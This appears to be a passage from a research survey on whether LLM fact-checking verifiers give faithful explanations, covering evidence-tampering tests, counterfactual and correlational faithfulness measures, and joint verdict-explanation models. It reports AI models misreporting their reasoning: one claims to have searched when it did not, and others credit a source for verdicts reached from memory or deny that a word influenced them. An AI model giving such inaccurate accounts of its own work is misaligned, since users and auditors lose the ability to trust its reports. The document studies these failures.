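In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on real fact-checking articles that had been deliberately damaged. The study used 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. Another LLM first removed sentences that revealed the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles in four ways: deleting random sentences, deleting those most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, and altering details in the most relevant sentences. Each method affected 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences.

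Altering details in the evidence reduced accuracy by far the most. With English evidence, Llama's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 22.1% at the lower level of alteration and 16.8% at the higher level. Deleting the most relevant sentences at the lower level reduced it only to 55.8%. In German, altered details reduced accuracy from 70.5% to 24.2%. Even with undamaged evidence, Llama scored only 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian, but translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.2% and 50.5%.

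The results are consistent with Llama relying on the supplied article, but they don't establish that it did. Nearly all the English claims were false, so accuracy mostly measured how often Llama answered Refuted. A fall in accuracy could mean that Llama accepted the altered details or that it abstained. The study also didn't test Llama without evidence, so when it still answered Refuted, it might have used memory or the unaltered part of the article. The scoring is slightly unclear too, because Shah describes counting only the claims whose correct label was Refuted, but the English percentages match counts out of all 190 claims.

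Two other LLMs scored the explanations out of 25. For Llama in English, one judge's average score fell only from 19 to 15.5 as accuracy fell from 80.0% to 16.8%. Shah suggests that such scoring may underestimate the damage. But the judges assessed how well the explanation used the supplied evidence and did not check the claim themselves, so an explanation that correctly repeated a false page deserved a good score. Three of the five criteria also concerned political, sociocultural or linguistic bias, and false details would not necessarily lower those scores. An explanation can therefore score high even when the verdict is wrong, and the score cannot show what caused the verdict.

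### Justifications written from memory

Bakke and Heggelund's experiment without retrieval includes a clear example of a justification that misrepresents its source. Llama had to write three questions about a claim, answer them from memory, and then justify a verdict. The claim was that Sean Connery had written to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. One answer began, "After conducting a thorough search, I could not find any credible sources", although no search had taken place. The justification then cited the lack of a credible source as a reason for the verdict Not Enough Evidence. The American journalist interviewed by Warren and colleagues had feared this kind of invention.

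When there is a page to cite, the problem is harder to see. Suppose S1 now gives 19 March 1934 and a verifier still answers Supported because it remembers 1932. It could justify the verdict in several ways:

| Justification | Grounded in S1? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| "S1 confirms that the bridge opened in 1932." | No | No |
| "The claim is right. S1 describes the bridge opening to traffic in March." | Only the month | No |
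| "S1 gives 1934, but I recall that the bridge opened in 1932 and think S1 is wrong." | Only the reported date | Yes |

A reader who opens S1 will immediately see the error in the first justification. The second is more dangerous because it describes S1 accurately but omits the year, which is the point in dispute.

### When overriding the page is right

The third justification describes sensible behaviour, because the bridge did open in 1932 and a verifier that rejects the altered page is correct. Researchers disagree about how to score this. Guan and colleagues, like Shah, compare verdicts with the truth, so resisting a false page counts as a success, whereas VitaminC and DRUID reward verdicts that follow the evidence, so it counts as a failure. The same change to a verifier could therefore raise its score on one test and lower it on another.

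Which policy is better depends on how reliable the page and the memory are. Suppose the page is wrong with probability e and memory with probability m, their errors are independent, and the claim is either true or false. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and the probability that it is the page is:

m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + e(1 − m)]

ChatGPT was wrong on 18% of FEVER claims when it answered from memory. Suppose a verifier has the same error rate, and its errors are independent of errors in the pages it reads. If 2% of pages are wrong, the page is right in about 91% of the cases where it disagrees with the model's memory, so the verifier should follow the page. If 30% are wrong, as might happen when people are spreading false information, the page is right in only 34% of disagreements, so the verifier should rely on memory. In practice the errors may not be independent, because the model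 may have learned the same falsehood that appears on the page.

A model's memory also goes out of date. Schuster and colleagues (2019) cite the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won in July 2019. A model trained before then would be wrong to reject an updated page about her victory.

The correct label also depends on what the verdict means. If it describes only the claim's relation to its source, as Guo and colleagues prefer, "Supported" is wrong when the only page gives 1934, even though the claim is true. A developer who wants this kind of verdict might choose an evidence-first design, which tries to prevent the model from overriding the evidence, while one who wants verdicts about the world should allow overrides.

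A justification is unfaithful if it credits the supplied page for a verdict that the model reached from memory. Disclosing that the model overrode the page does not make the verdict easy to check, because readers cannot look up a model's memory. But readers learn that the cited source disagrees with the verdict and that they need another source.

### When the fact-check is already in the data

Published fact-checks make all these experiments harder to interpret, because for many new claims the fact-check is the first page that plainly refutes them. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, discuss a claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. Before fact-checkers investigated it, nobody had much reason to publish a denial. Of 75 false claims whose fact-checks they analysed, fact-checkers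 had refuted only 20 with evidence that directly contradicted the claim.

Glockner and colleagues found signs of a published fact-check, or of text repeating its conclusion, in the evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC. On PolitiFact claims, BERT's F1 was 59.3 when the evidence contained such a leak and 25.9 when none was detected. Such leaks help explain how the models Hansen and colleagues tested could do well without seeing the claim. Excluding the original fact-checker's website did not prevent leaks, because other sites had checked the same claims or repeated the result.

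A verifier that copies a published verdict depends on its evidence, so a justification that cites the fact-check may be faithful. But the test then shows little about whether the verifier can assess evidence for a claim that nobody has checked. DRUID deliberately includes a summary from the original fact-checking site for each claim, so some of the influence measured there may come from the verifier reading a journalist's conclusion.

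An LLM may also have been trained on the fact-check. Its verdict without evidence could then come from PolitiFact's memorized rating, even if it learned nothing else about the subject. If the page supplied later repeats that rating, we can't tell from the verdict whether the model used the page or its training. Editing the page to contradict the rating separates the two, but a model that keeps its original verdict may be relying on the memorized rating rather than the facts behind it.

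Shah tried to limit this problem by choosing models developed before the source dataset appeared in July 2025. But the dataset collects articles that fact-checkers had already published, so the models could still have learned from the originals. Removing verdict sentences from the supplied articles does not stop a model from using verdicts it learned in training. A cleaner test would use claims first made after the model's training ended, with evidence published before anyone had checked them.

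## Counterfactual editing tests of written explanations

Researchers can test a highlighted sentence by deleting it, but they cannot test a written justification this way. Instead, they can make a small change to the input that alters the verdict, then check whether the new justification mentions the change. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the counterfactual test, which several later studies adapt.

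### Inserting a word

The test has three steps:

1. Researchers insert a word or short phrase into the input and run the model again.
2. They keep the cases in which the model's answer changes.
3. They read the explanation of the new answer and count it as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

For the bridge, researchers might change the claim to "The Sydney Harbour Bridge officially opened in 1932". Suppose the verdict then changes from Supported to Not Enough Information. The justification "S1 describes an opening to traffic but not an official opening" would pass, but "The evidence gives no reliable date" would fail because it omits the only thing that changed. The test assesses only the justification, so an explanation can fail even if the new verdict is reasonable, as it may well be here.

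In one real case, a model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered that the first neither implied nor contradicted the second. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it answered that the two contradicted each other, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

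Atanasova and colleagues trained a second model, the editor, to suggest insertions that would change the answer. It tried four candidates at each of four random positions. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They tested four versions of a small language model, T5-base, on three datasets. The table shows the percentage of all test items in which an insertion changed the answer but the explanation did not mention the insertion, taking the highest figure from the four versions.

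| Dataset | Task | Editor alone | Editor and random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 27.39% | 37.04% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 46.38% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | Pick which of two sentences goes against common sense | 39.50% | 51.90% |

The 59.04% is the product of two rates. Insertions changed the answer for 67.45% of the items, and in 87.54% of those the explanation left the insertion out. Some later studies report only the second kind of rate, so their figures look higher.

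These percentages also depend on how many insertions the researchers tried per item, because a single unmentioned insertion is enough to count an item as unfaithful. If each insertion had an independent 5% chance of producing an unfaithful explanation, researchers would find at least one for 56% of items after 16 attempts and for 81% after 32. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts could raise the rate and warn against reading their figures as an overall estimate of unfaithfulness.

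The four versions differed in whether one network or two produced the answer and explanation, and in whether the explanation was written to fit a given answer. None was consistently the most faithful. With both kinds of insertion, the versions that wrote explanations for a given answer did better in four of six comparisons. Writing an explanation after choosing an answer therefore doesn't necessarily make it less faithful, at least by this measure.

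### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

The study's second test checks whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to produce the same answer. Researchers build a new input from the explanation and give it to the model. If the answer changes, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

This test is easy to run on ComVE, where the model sees one sensible sentence and one that goes against common sense. Researchers replace the sensible sentence with the model's explanation. In one case, the model saw "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picked the second and explained, "Monkeys have short necks." When that explanation replaced the sentence about giraffes, the model picked the explanation as the sentence that goes against common sense.

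Most e-SNLI explanations follow fixed patterns, such as "X is the same as Y", so the researchers took X and Y as the new pair of sentences, provided each had a subject and a verb. This worked for between 39% and 45% of the items. They couldn't find suitable rules for CoS-E.

The test found unfaithful explanations for 22.7% to 40.3% of ComVE items, depending on the model version. For e-SNLI, the paper's results table gives 7.7% to 9.7%, although its text gives a maximum of 14%. The e-SNLI rates are lower partly because the researchers could rebuild so few of the inputs.

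In the bridge example, the test would replace all the evidence with a sentence from the justification, such as "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932." A verifier that used S1 should still answer Supported, but so would one that had memorized the date. Passing this test, like a good sufficiency score, therefore doesn't show that the verifier used S1.

### From sentence pairs to fact-checking

Of the three datasets, e-SNLI is closest to fact-checking. In each example, the first sentence serves as the evidence and the second as the claim, and the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral correspond to Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Information. A verifier that compares claims with evidence in this way could omit an inserted word from its explanation for the same reasons.

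The rates are much less likely to transfer to fact-checking. The e-SNLI sentences describe everyday scenes, so a model cannot have memorized whether a particular man wore a blue suit. A verifier may well have memorized when a famous bridge opened, so inserting "officially" might not change its verdict. Its justification could still wrongly credit S1, but the test would miss this because it only examines justifications when the verdict changes. A single insertion could also have less influence if other passages repeat the same fact.

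A better version for fact-checking would therefore change facts as well as add words. If researchers changed the date in S1 to 1934 and the verdict became Refuted, a faithful justification should mention the new date. If the verdict stayed the same, they would need the substitution tests from the previous section to find out why.

### What an omission shows

An inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to something else. For example, "officially" might lead a verifier to focus on the phrase "to traffic" in S1, and a justification that mentioned only that phrase would fail the test despite being partly accurate. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that such cases are rare, but they did not check. They argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, since the answer changed only when they added it.

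They also accept that an explanation may omit the inserted word and still describe other real influences. The test therefore detects missing reasons more reliably than false ones, though for an auditor it is still serious if an explanation omits the word that reversed the verdict.

A program that looks for the word "officially" would also miss paraphrases such as "S1 does not describe a formal ceremony", which refers to the official opening. One of the researchers read 800 explanations, 100 for each model, and found no paraphrased mentions. That is reassuring for these models, whose explanations tend to be short and formulaic, but LLMs write more freely, so their explanations would need a separate check.

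*From Plausible to Actionable* adds that answers can be sensitive to a prompt's exact wording, and recommends measuring that sensitivity separately. If adding "famously" changed the verdict on the bridge as often as adding "officially" did, the test would show that the verifier was unstable and its justification was poor. A faithful explanation would then have to say that the claim lacks support because it contains the word "famously". A system that had learned to write convincing explanations would be unlikely to say this because it sounds absurd.

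### Mentioning every word

A model could pass the counterfactual test by repeating its entire input in every explanation, since the inserted word would always appear. But the reader would not learn which words influenced the model's prediction. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Camburu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a correlational test, which rewards a model for mentioning influential words more often than unimportant ones.

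They measure a word's influence by how far it shifts the probabilities of the possible answers:

shift = ½ × Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the answers y

Suppose a verifier's initial probabilities, P, are 0.90 for Supported, 0.08 for Not Enough Information and 0.02 for Refuted. After researchers insert the word "officially", the probabilities, now Q, become 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. The shift is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q, or (0.60 + 0.57 + 0.03) / 2 = 0.60.

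The score is the correlation between these shifts and whether the explanation mentions the word:

r = [(M₁ − M₀) / s] × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the average shift for words the explanations mention, M₀ the average for words they omit, and s the standard deviation of all the shifts. There are n₁ mentioned words, n₀ omitted words and n words in total. The result lies between −1 and 1. The next table applies the formula to two invented verifiers whose verdicts respond in the same way but whose justifications differ.

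| Inserted word | Shift | Does verifier A mention it? | Does verifier B mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| officially | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| partly | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| famously | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| proudly | 0.10 | No | No |

Verifier A scores 0.94 and verifier B only 0.24, although each mentions two words. If a verifier mentioned all four words, there would be no omitted words to compare, so researchers treat its score as zero. Unlike the original test, this one can also detect a word that lowered the verifier's confidence without changing its verdict.

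*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) simplifies the measure by recording only whether each insertion changed the answer. This makes it usable when a model does not reveal its probabilities. Suppose 50 insertions change the answer and 50 do not, and the explanations mention 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. The correlation is then:

(30 × 40 − 20 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 0.41

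The study proves that a model's expected score cannot exceed zero unless its mentions reflect which words matter. But neither version checks what the explanation states about the word. For example, "The word 'officially' makes no difference here" would count as a mention even if that word had reversed the verdict.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests do not measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs on different inputs without examining how it produced them. A model might choose its answer through one internal process and write a matching explanation through another. Its outputs would be consistent, but the explanation would not describe what led to the answer.

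Parcalabescu and Frank regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. On that view, failing a test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but a good score cannot establish that it is faithful.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on the same 11 open LLMs and five tasks and got widely different results. They also introduced their own measure, CC-SHAP, which needs no specially written edits. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. If a verifier's verdict depended mainly on the words of the bridge claim while its justification depended mainly on S1, CC-SHAP would give a low score, which would be a warning sign that the verdict came from memory. Parcalabescu and Frank nevertheless describe CC-SHAP as another measure of self-consistency, since the same words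 could contribute to the answer and explanation for different reasons.

Disagreement between faithfulness measures remains a problem. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two automated measures to explanations from four LLMs on six datasets, including e-SNLI. The measures gave conflicting labels to about half of the explanations.

One measure averaged three scores and labelled the top quarter in each dataset as faithful. For the other, Dhaini and colleagues adapted a check from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which had found that results depended heavily on the model and dataset. They rewrote each explanation to support another answer, gave the model the rewritten version as context, and labelled the original faithful if the model switched to that answer. But a verifier that had recalled the bridge's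 opening date from training might still switch its answer when given an explanation with the date 1934. The test would then label its original explanation faithful even though that explanation wrongly credited S1.

The cut-off also partly explains the 50% disagreement. If the second measure labelled half the explanations faithful and were unrelated to the first, the two would disagree on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 50% of cases. The result is a good reason not to rely on one measure, but it doesn't show which is wrong.

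Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether explanations with high faithfulness scores made better examples in a prompt. Choosing them instead of random explanations raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. The examples came from questions the model had originally answered wrongly, with new explanations written for the correct answers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well models report the reasons for their own decisions.

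### Predicting the model's next answer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly altered question.

The study found that LLMs' explanations of their own answers helped predict what the models would do next. This is evidence against the view that such explanations are pure rationalization, but it does not mean that any particular explanation was complete or described the model's internal process.

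In fact-checking, this approach would expose a verifier that credited S1 but relied on its memory. If S1 were edited to give 1934, the justification would lead an observer to predict the wrong verdict. An explanation might also improve an observer's predictions just by supplying facts about the subject, so the test needs to separate that benefit from the benefit of learning about the model. One way is to compare the model's explanation with one that another model wrote for the same answer.

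### Self-critique

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) tested whether LLMs could improve their own explanations without further training. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, up to three times, while the answer stays fixed.

The researchers tried two kinds of feedback. The model either wrote a general critique of its explanation or received the five input words that seemed most important for its answer. The researchers found these words using attention weights or Integrated Gradients, or by asking the model to score the words.

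The experiments covered four LLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with 20 insertions per item. Explanations initially omitted an average of 54.81% of the insertions that changed an answer. This share fell to 36.02% with words chosen by attention, 37.23% with words chosen by the model, and 47.58% with a general critique written by the model. The similar results for attention and the model's own choices suggest that LLMs can often identify relevant words when asked directly.

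However, the test counted a word as mentioned whenever it appeared in the explanation, and the feedback encouraged the model to include more of the input. Explanations also became longer with each round. Length does not explain all of the improvement, because general critiques produced the longest explanations but helped much less. Wang and Atanasova did not measure whether the new explanations also mentioned more words that had no effect. A correlational test would show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right words.

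### Training models to report what mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained models by rewarding explanations that mentioned an insertion that had changed the model's answer, or omitted one that had not. The insertion had changed the answer in half the training examples, so mentioning every insertion would earn the reward only half the time.

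The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and inserted either random words or suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." For random words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. Qwen's correlation is about the same as in the earlier example, where explanations mentioned 30 of 50 influential words and 10 of 50 unimportant ones.

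A separate experiment trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. Training raised the correlation between their replies and the truth from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when these models explained their answers freely, they still did not mention the influences they had learned to detect, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision.

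*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* suggested training for one kind of explanation and testing on others, to avoid rewarding a narrow trick. Cheah and colleagues ran a similar check across kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words scored 0.178 on suggestions about the answer, but Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model did when trained on suggestions and tested on random words. The training taught a useful habit, but the evidence that it taught general self-reporting is weak.

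The researchers also decided which insertions were influential before training and did not update those labels as the models changed, so an insertion that originally reversed an answer might no longer do so. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final evaluation used old or new answers, so it is hard to tell how far the scores describe the trained models' own decisions. Explanations became shorter, which reduced false mentions but could leave readers with less context.

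*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking only the influences a model reports can reward it for reporting fewer, so an auditor should choose some checks independently of what the model reports.

### Explaining conflicts between sources

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, applied the correlational test directly to fact-checking. Their method, CLUE, explains why a verifier is uncertain by pointing to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. The verifier reads a claim with two or three passages. CLUE measures its uncertainty as entropy:

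u = −Σ p(y) × log p(y), summed over the verdicts y

Entropy is high when several verdicts have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. If one passage dated the bridge's opening to 1932 and another to 1934, the verifier might assign probabilities of 0.45 to Supported, 0.45 to Refuted and 0.10 to Not Enough Information. The entropy would be 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three verdicts.

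To find possible causes, CLUE selects the attention head in the network's last layer that matters most to the verdict. It uses that head's attention weights to link phrases in the claim and the passages, such as "opened in 1932" and "opened in 1934". Another LLM, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then prompts the verifier to explain how the three highest-scoring pairs affect its confidence.

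A second version also steers the verifier's attention while it writes. In 100 selected attention heads, this version multiplies the weight on words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales the weights. This shifts attention toward the conflict the verifier is supposed to explain. But the steering is already active when the verifier states its verdict, so it could alter the verdict as well as the explanation.

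Sun and colleagues scored faithfulness by inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as in the earlier tests. They measured the absolute change in entropy instead of the shift in probabilities, then calculated its correlation with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. They tested three LLMs of 9 to 14 billion parameters on 600 examples from DRUID and 600 from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims.

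| Method | Range of correlations on HealthVer | Range of correlations on DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.105 to −0.028 | −0.130 to −0.080 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steering | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

The ordinary prompt already included an instruction to point out conflicting or supporting phrases, yet the verifier's explanations tended to mention the less influential insertions. This is more direct evidence of a problem in fact-checking than the results on sentence pairs or commonsense questions. CLUE removed the negative correlation in every case, but even its best score, 0.102, is weak, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in how much the insertions changed entropy.

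The score also measures influence on uncertainty, which can differ from influence on the verdict. If inserting a word changed the probabilities from 90% Supported to 90% Refuted, with 5% for each of the other verdicts, entropy would stay the same and the score would show no effect, even though the verdict had reversed. An auditor would need the original correlational test as well.

CLUE's explanations mentioned at most 44% of the conflicting phrase pairs it supplied. Steering raised this share and the faithfulness score for every model and dataset, but twelve human raters slightly preferred the unsteered version overall. Sun and colleagues suggest that the steered explanations could sound less natural because some selected phrases were fragments.

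## Disagreement between the verdict and its explanation in jointly trained models

Some justifications contradict the verdict they accompany, a failure that can be detected without editing the input. In the Labor Day case described earlier, the verifier's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read Supported, so a reader who saw both could not tell which to believe.

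Training one model to produce both the verdict and the explanation may not prevent the two from disagreeing. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) built an early jointly trained system and compared it with models trained separately for each task.

### One model with two outputs

They used LIAR-PLUS, a dataset drawn from PolitiFact's articles. The articles average 904 words, excluding the short summary at the end, which served as the reference explanation. The researchers removed sentences that named the rating, then trained the model on 10,146 claims and tested it on 1,255. Because the model read a journalist's finished article, it had to summarize an existing fact-check rather than check the claim itself.

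The model selects four sentences from the article rather than writing its own text. Four sentences is the average length of a summary. To create training labels, a program chose the four sentences that best matched the summary on ROUGE-2, a measure based on shared pairs of consecutive words. The model learned to give those sentences high scores.

Both tasks use DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn the claim and the article into numerical features. Separate layers then calculate the sentence scores and the verdict, which is one of PolitiFact's six ratings. Before those final steps, another layer mixes features from the two tasks in proportions that the model learns. Training minimises a combined loss:

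loss = 0.9 × sentence penalty + 0.1 × verdict penalty

The sentence penalty rises when the model's scores depart from the program's choices, and the verdict penalty rises when the model gives a low probability to PolitiFact's rating. The researchers chose the weights by trial, and the best ones brought the two penalties to roughly the same scale.

The joint model's F1 for verdicts was 0.323, compared with 0.313 for a model trained only on verdicts. Chance could easily produce a difference that small on 1,255 claims. A model that read the journalist's summary instead of the article scored 0.443, but one that read only the four matching sentences scored 0.300. The joint model therefore learned to select sentences that omit some of the information needed to reach the verdict.

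Three people ranked explanations for 40 claims, with 1 as the best rank. The joint model's explanations averaged an overall rank of 1.90, compared with 2.03 for a model trained only to select sentences and 1.58 for the journalists' summaries. The joint model also ranked better than the sentence-selection model for covering the important points, with an average of 1.68 compared with 1.89. But the raters agreed only weakly, and one slightly preferred the sentence-selection model overall.

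The joint model's selections matched the summaries slightly less well than the separate model's. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the joint model had begun to favour sentences that mattered for the verdict over sentences that resembled the summary. For the claim that Gwen Moore was Wisconsin's most absent member of Congress, the separate model's selection ended with a question about whether this was true, while the joint model's included a sentence that ranked her first in the state's delegation for missed votes. If the researchers are right, joint training brings the verdict and the explanation closer together.

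### Why the loss permits contradictions

Neither penalty compares the explanation with the model's own verdict. Suppose the claim is that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934. The evidence includes S1, which gives the opening year as 1932, and a misleading sentence, S5: "A 1934 brochure advertises the newly opened bridge." The correct verdict is Refuted, and the correct explanation is S1.

Suppose a model wrongly answers Supported, giving Refuted a probability of only 0.20. It might select S1, which contradicts its verdict, or S5, which appears to support it. Each penalty in the table is an average over these two sentences, assuming the model gives the selected sentence a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05.

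| Output | Sentence penalty | Verdict penalty | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, explained by S1 | 0.05 | 1.61 | 0.21 |
| Supported, explained by S5 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.86 |

Joint training encourages the verdict and explanation to agree only indirectly, because a correct verdict and a correct explanation will usually agree. When the verdict is wrong, training still pushes the explanation towards the sentences that match the journalist's summary, so an output that contradicts itself has a much lower loss than one whose explanation supports the wrong verdict.

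The shared features make the verdict and explanation more likely to agree, since both may depend on the same reading of the date. But the verdict layer can also use features that have little effect on the sentence scores, such as telltale words in the claim. After training, a developer could delete the final layer that scores the sentences, and every verdict would stay the same.

Other joint models write the verdict first and then a free-text explanation. The explanation can adapt to the verdict, which should make contradictions rarer, but the verdict still does not depend on the explanation because the model writes it first. Ensuring that the verdict depends on the explanation or the selected evidence requires a bottleneck, which lets the system compute the verdict only from that text.

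### Guessing the verdict from the explanation

A simple way to detect disagreement is to hide the verdict, show people the explanation, and ask them which verdict it supports. Atanasova and colleagues did this with two annotators per explanation, who judged the claim true or false or said they had too little information.

| Annotators' answers | Journalists' summaries | Joint model | Separate model |
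|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose the correct label | 40.3% | 30.0% | 23.7% |
| Both chose the wrong label | 6.4% | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| Both said there was too little information | 6.5% | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| They disagreed | 46.8% | 42.5% | 40.0% |

The joint model did better than the separate one, but the counts were 24 and 19 explanations out of 80, so the advantage is uncertain. Even for the journalists' summaries, the annotators disagreed almost half the time.

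The comparison also checked the annotators' answers against PolitiFact's rating, not the model's own verdict. The joint model was often wrong, and in those cases the test would have counted an explanation as a success if it led both annotators to the correct label, even though it contradicted the model's verdict. To measure disagreement, researchers would have to compare the annotators' answers with the model's verdict.

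### Coherence with the claim

Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, the paper that introduced PubHealth, proposed three formal properties:

- Strong global coherence requires every sentence of the explanation to imply the claim.
- Weak global coherence requires that no sentence contradict the claim.
- Local coherence requires that no two sentences of the explanation contradict each other.

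For the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, the explanation "The bridge opened on 19 March 1932. It carries trains and cars" satisfies weak global coherence and local coherence. It does not satisfy strong global coherence, because the fact that the bridge carries trains and cars does not imply that it opened in 1932.

These definitions suit true claims better than false ones, since a good explanation of a Refuted verdict must contradict the claim. Kotonya and Toni therefore treated such a contradiction as neutral if the claim's original label was false. This avoids penalising good explanations but relies on the dataset's label instead of the system's verdict. If a system answered Supported for a false claim and its explanation argued for Refuted, the explanation could still pass.

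Their own system could produce such a mismatch because one model predicted the verdict and another wrote the explanation. They left agreement between the two to future work.

Five annotators assessed explanations for 25 claims. They found weak global coherence in 98.4% of the journalists' explanations, 88.8% of those from a model trained on other topics, and 76.8% of those from a model trained on PubHealth. Training on health claims thus lowered weak global coherence but raised strong global coherence from 53.6% to 60.4%. The sample was small and agreement between annotators was often low.

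Kotonya and Toni also used models that predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The models rated less than 9% of the journalists' explanations as having strong global coherence, while the annotators rated 76.8% that way. Part of the gap may arise because the researchers asked people about an explanation's relevance to the claim, which is a looser requirement than implication. The automatic scores were closer to human judgements for the other two properties. *RU22Fact* (2024), a study of claims about the war in Ukraine, reached the same conclusion about which properties such models can assess.

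Later results are mixed on whether asking a model for both a verdict and an explanation improves coherence. In *Tell Me Why* (2024), LLMs explained public-health claims either as a separate task or as part of a joint task. According to one automatic judge, the share of explanations with local coherence fell from 81% to 64% for Llama-70B in the joint task, but rose from 44% to 71% for Vicuna-13B. The study's automatic measures correlated only weakly with human ratings, so readers may not notice these changes.

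### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Another approach tests whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that an explanation can do this just by restating the answer. For example, "The claim is false" reveals a Refuted verdict without giving a reason for it.

Their score, LAS, controls for such leakage. The observer, usually another language model, predicts the answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation leaks if the observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the input. The researchers calculate how much the explanation improves predictions in the leaking and non-leaking groups separately, then average the two:

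LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Each gain is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose an observer predicts a verifier's verdicts on 100 claims:

| Group | Claims | Correct from the input alone | Correct with the explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 76 | +0.20 |
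| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |

The observer's overall accuracy rises from 72% to 86%, but LAS is only (0.20 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.05, because the explanations raise accuracy by 20 points when they give away the verdict and lower it by 10 points when they do not. Explanations that argue for a different verdict can cause such a drop. If the observer correctly predicts Refuted from the input but switches to Supported after reading the explanation, that case counts as −1.

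The adjustment does not remove leaking explanations, because they often also contain useful reasons. Human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on a commonsense question dataset and 97% on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier. LAS controls for something close to what Atanasova and colleagues wanted, since their annotators succeeded when the explanation alone revealed the right label. A reader needs the explanation to point to the verdict, but an explanation that does so may not add any information about the model.

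Hase and colleagues checked the automatic observer by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53, but their scores for individual explanations correlated at only 0.29. LAS is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to judging a single explanation.

### Agreement produced by rationalization

Hase and colleagues compared two joint T5 models, each using a single network for the answer and the explanation. Only one model received its own answer before writing the explanation. The table gives leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) in percentage points.

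| Source of the explanation | Sentence pairs | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model, without its answer | −15.83 | −7.07 |
| Joint model, given its answer | 4.34 | −1.31 |
| People explaining the human label | 4.31 | 14.73 |

Explanations that the model wrote without being given its answer often misled the observer. When the model was given the answer it had already chosen and wrote an explanation to fit it, its score improved on both datasets and matched the human score on sentence pairs.

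An explanation that agrees with the verdict may be faithful, but an agreement score cannot show whether it is, because a competent rationalization would also agree. Disagreement does show that something is wrong with the output. One way to test for faithfulness is to force the model to give the opposite verdict and see whether its explanation changes to support it.

Human ratings did not separate the two either. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowd workers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer, and the ratings did not correlate well with LAS.

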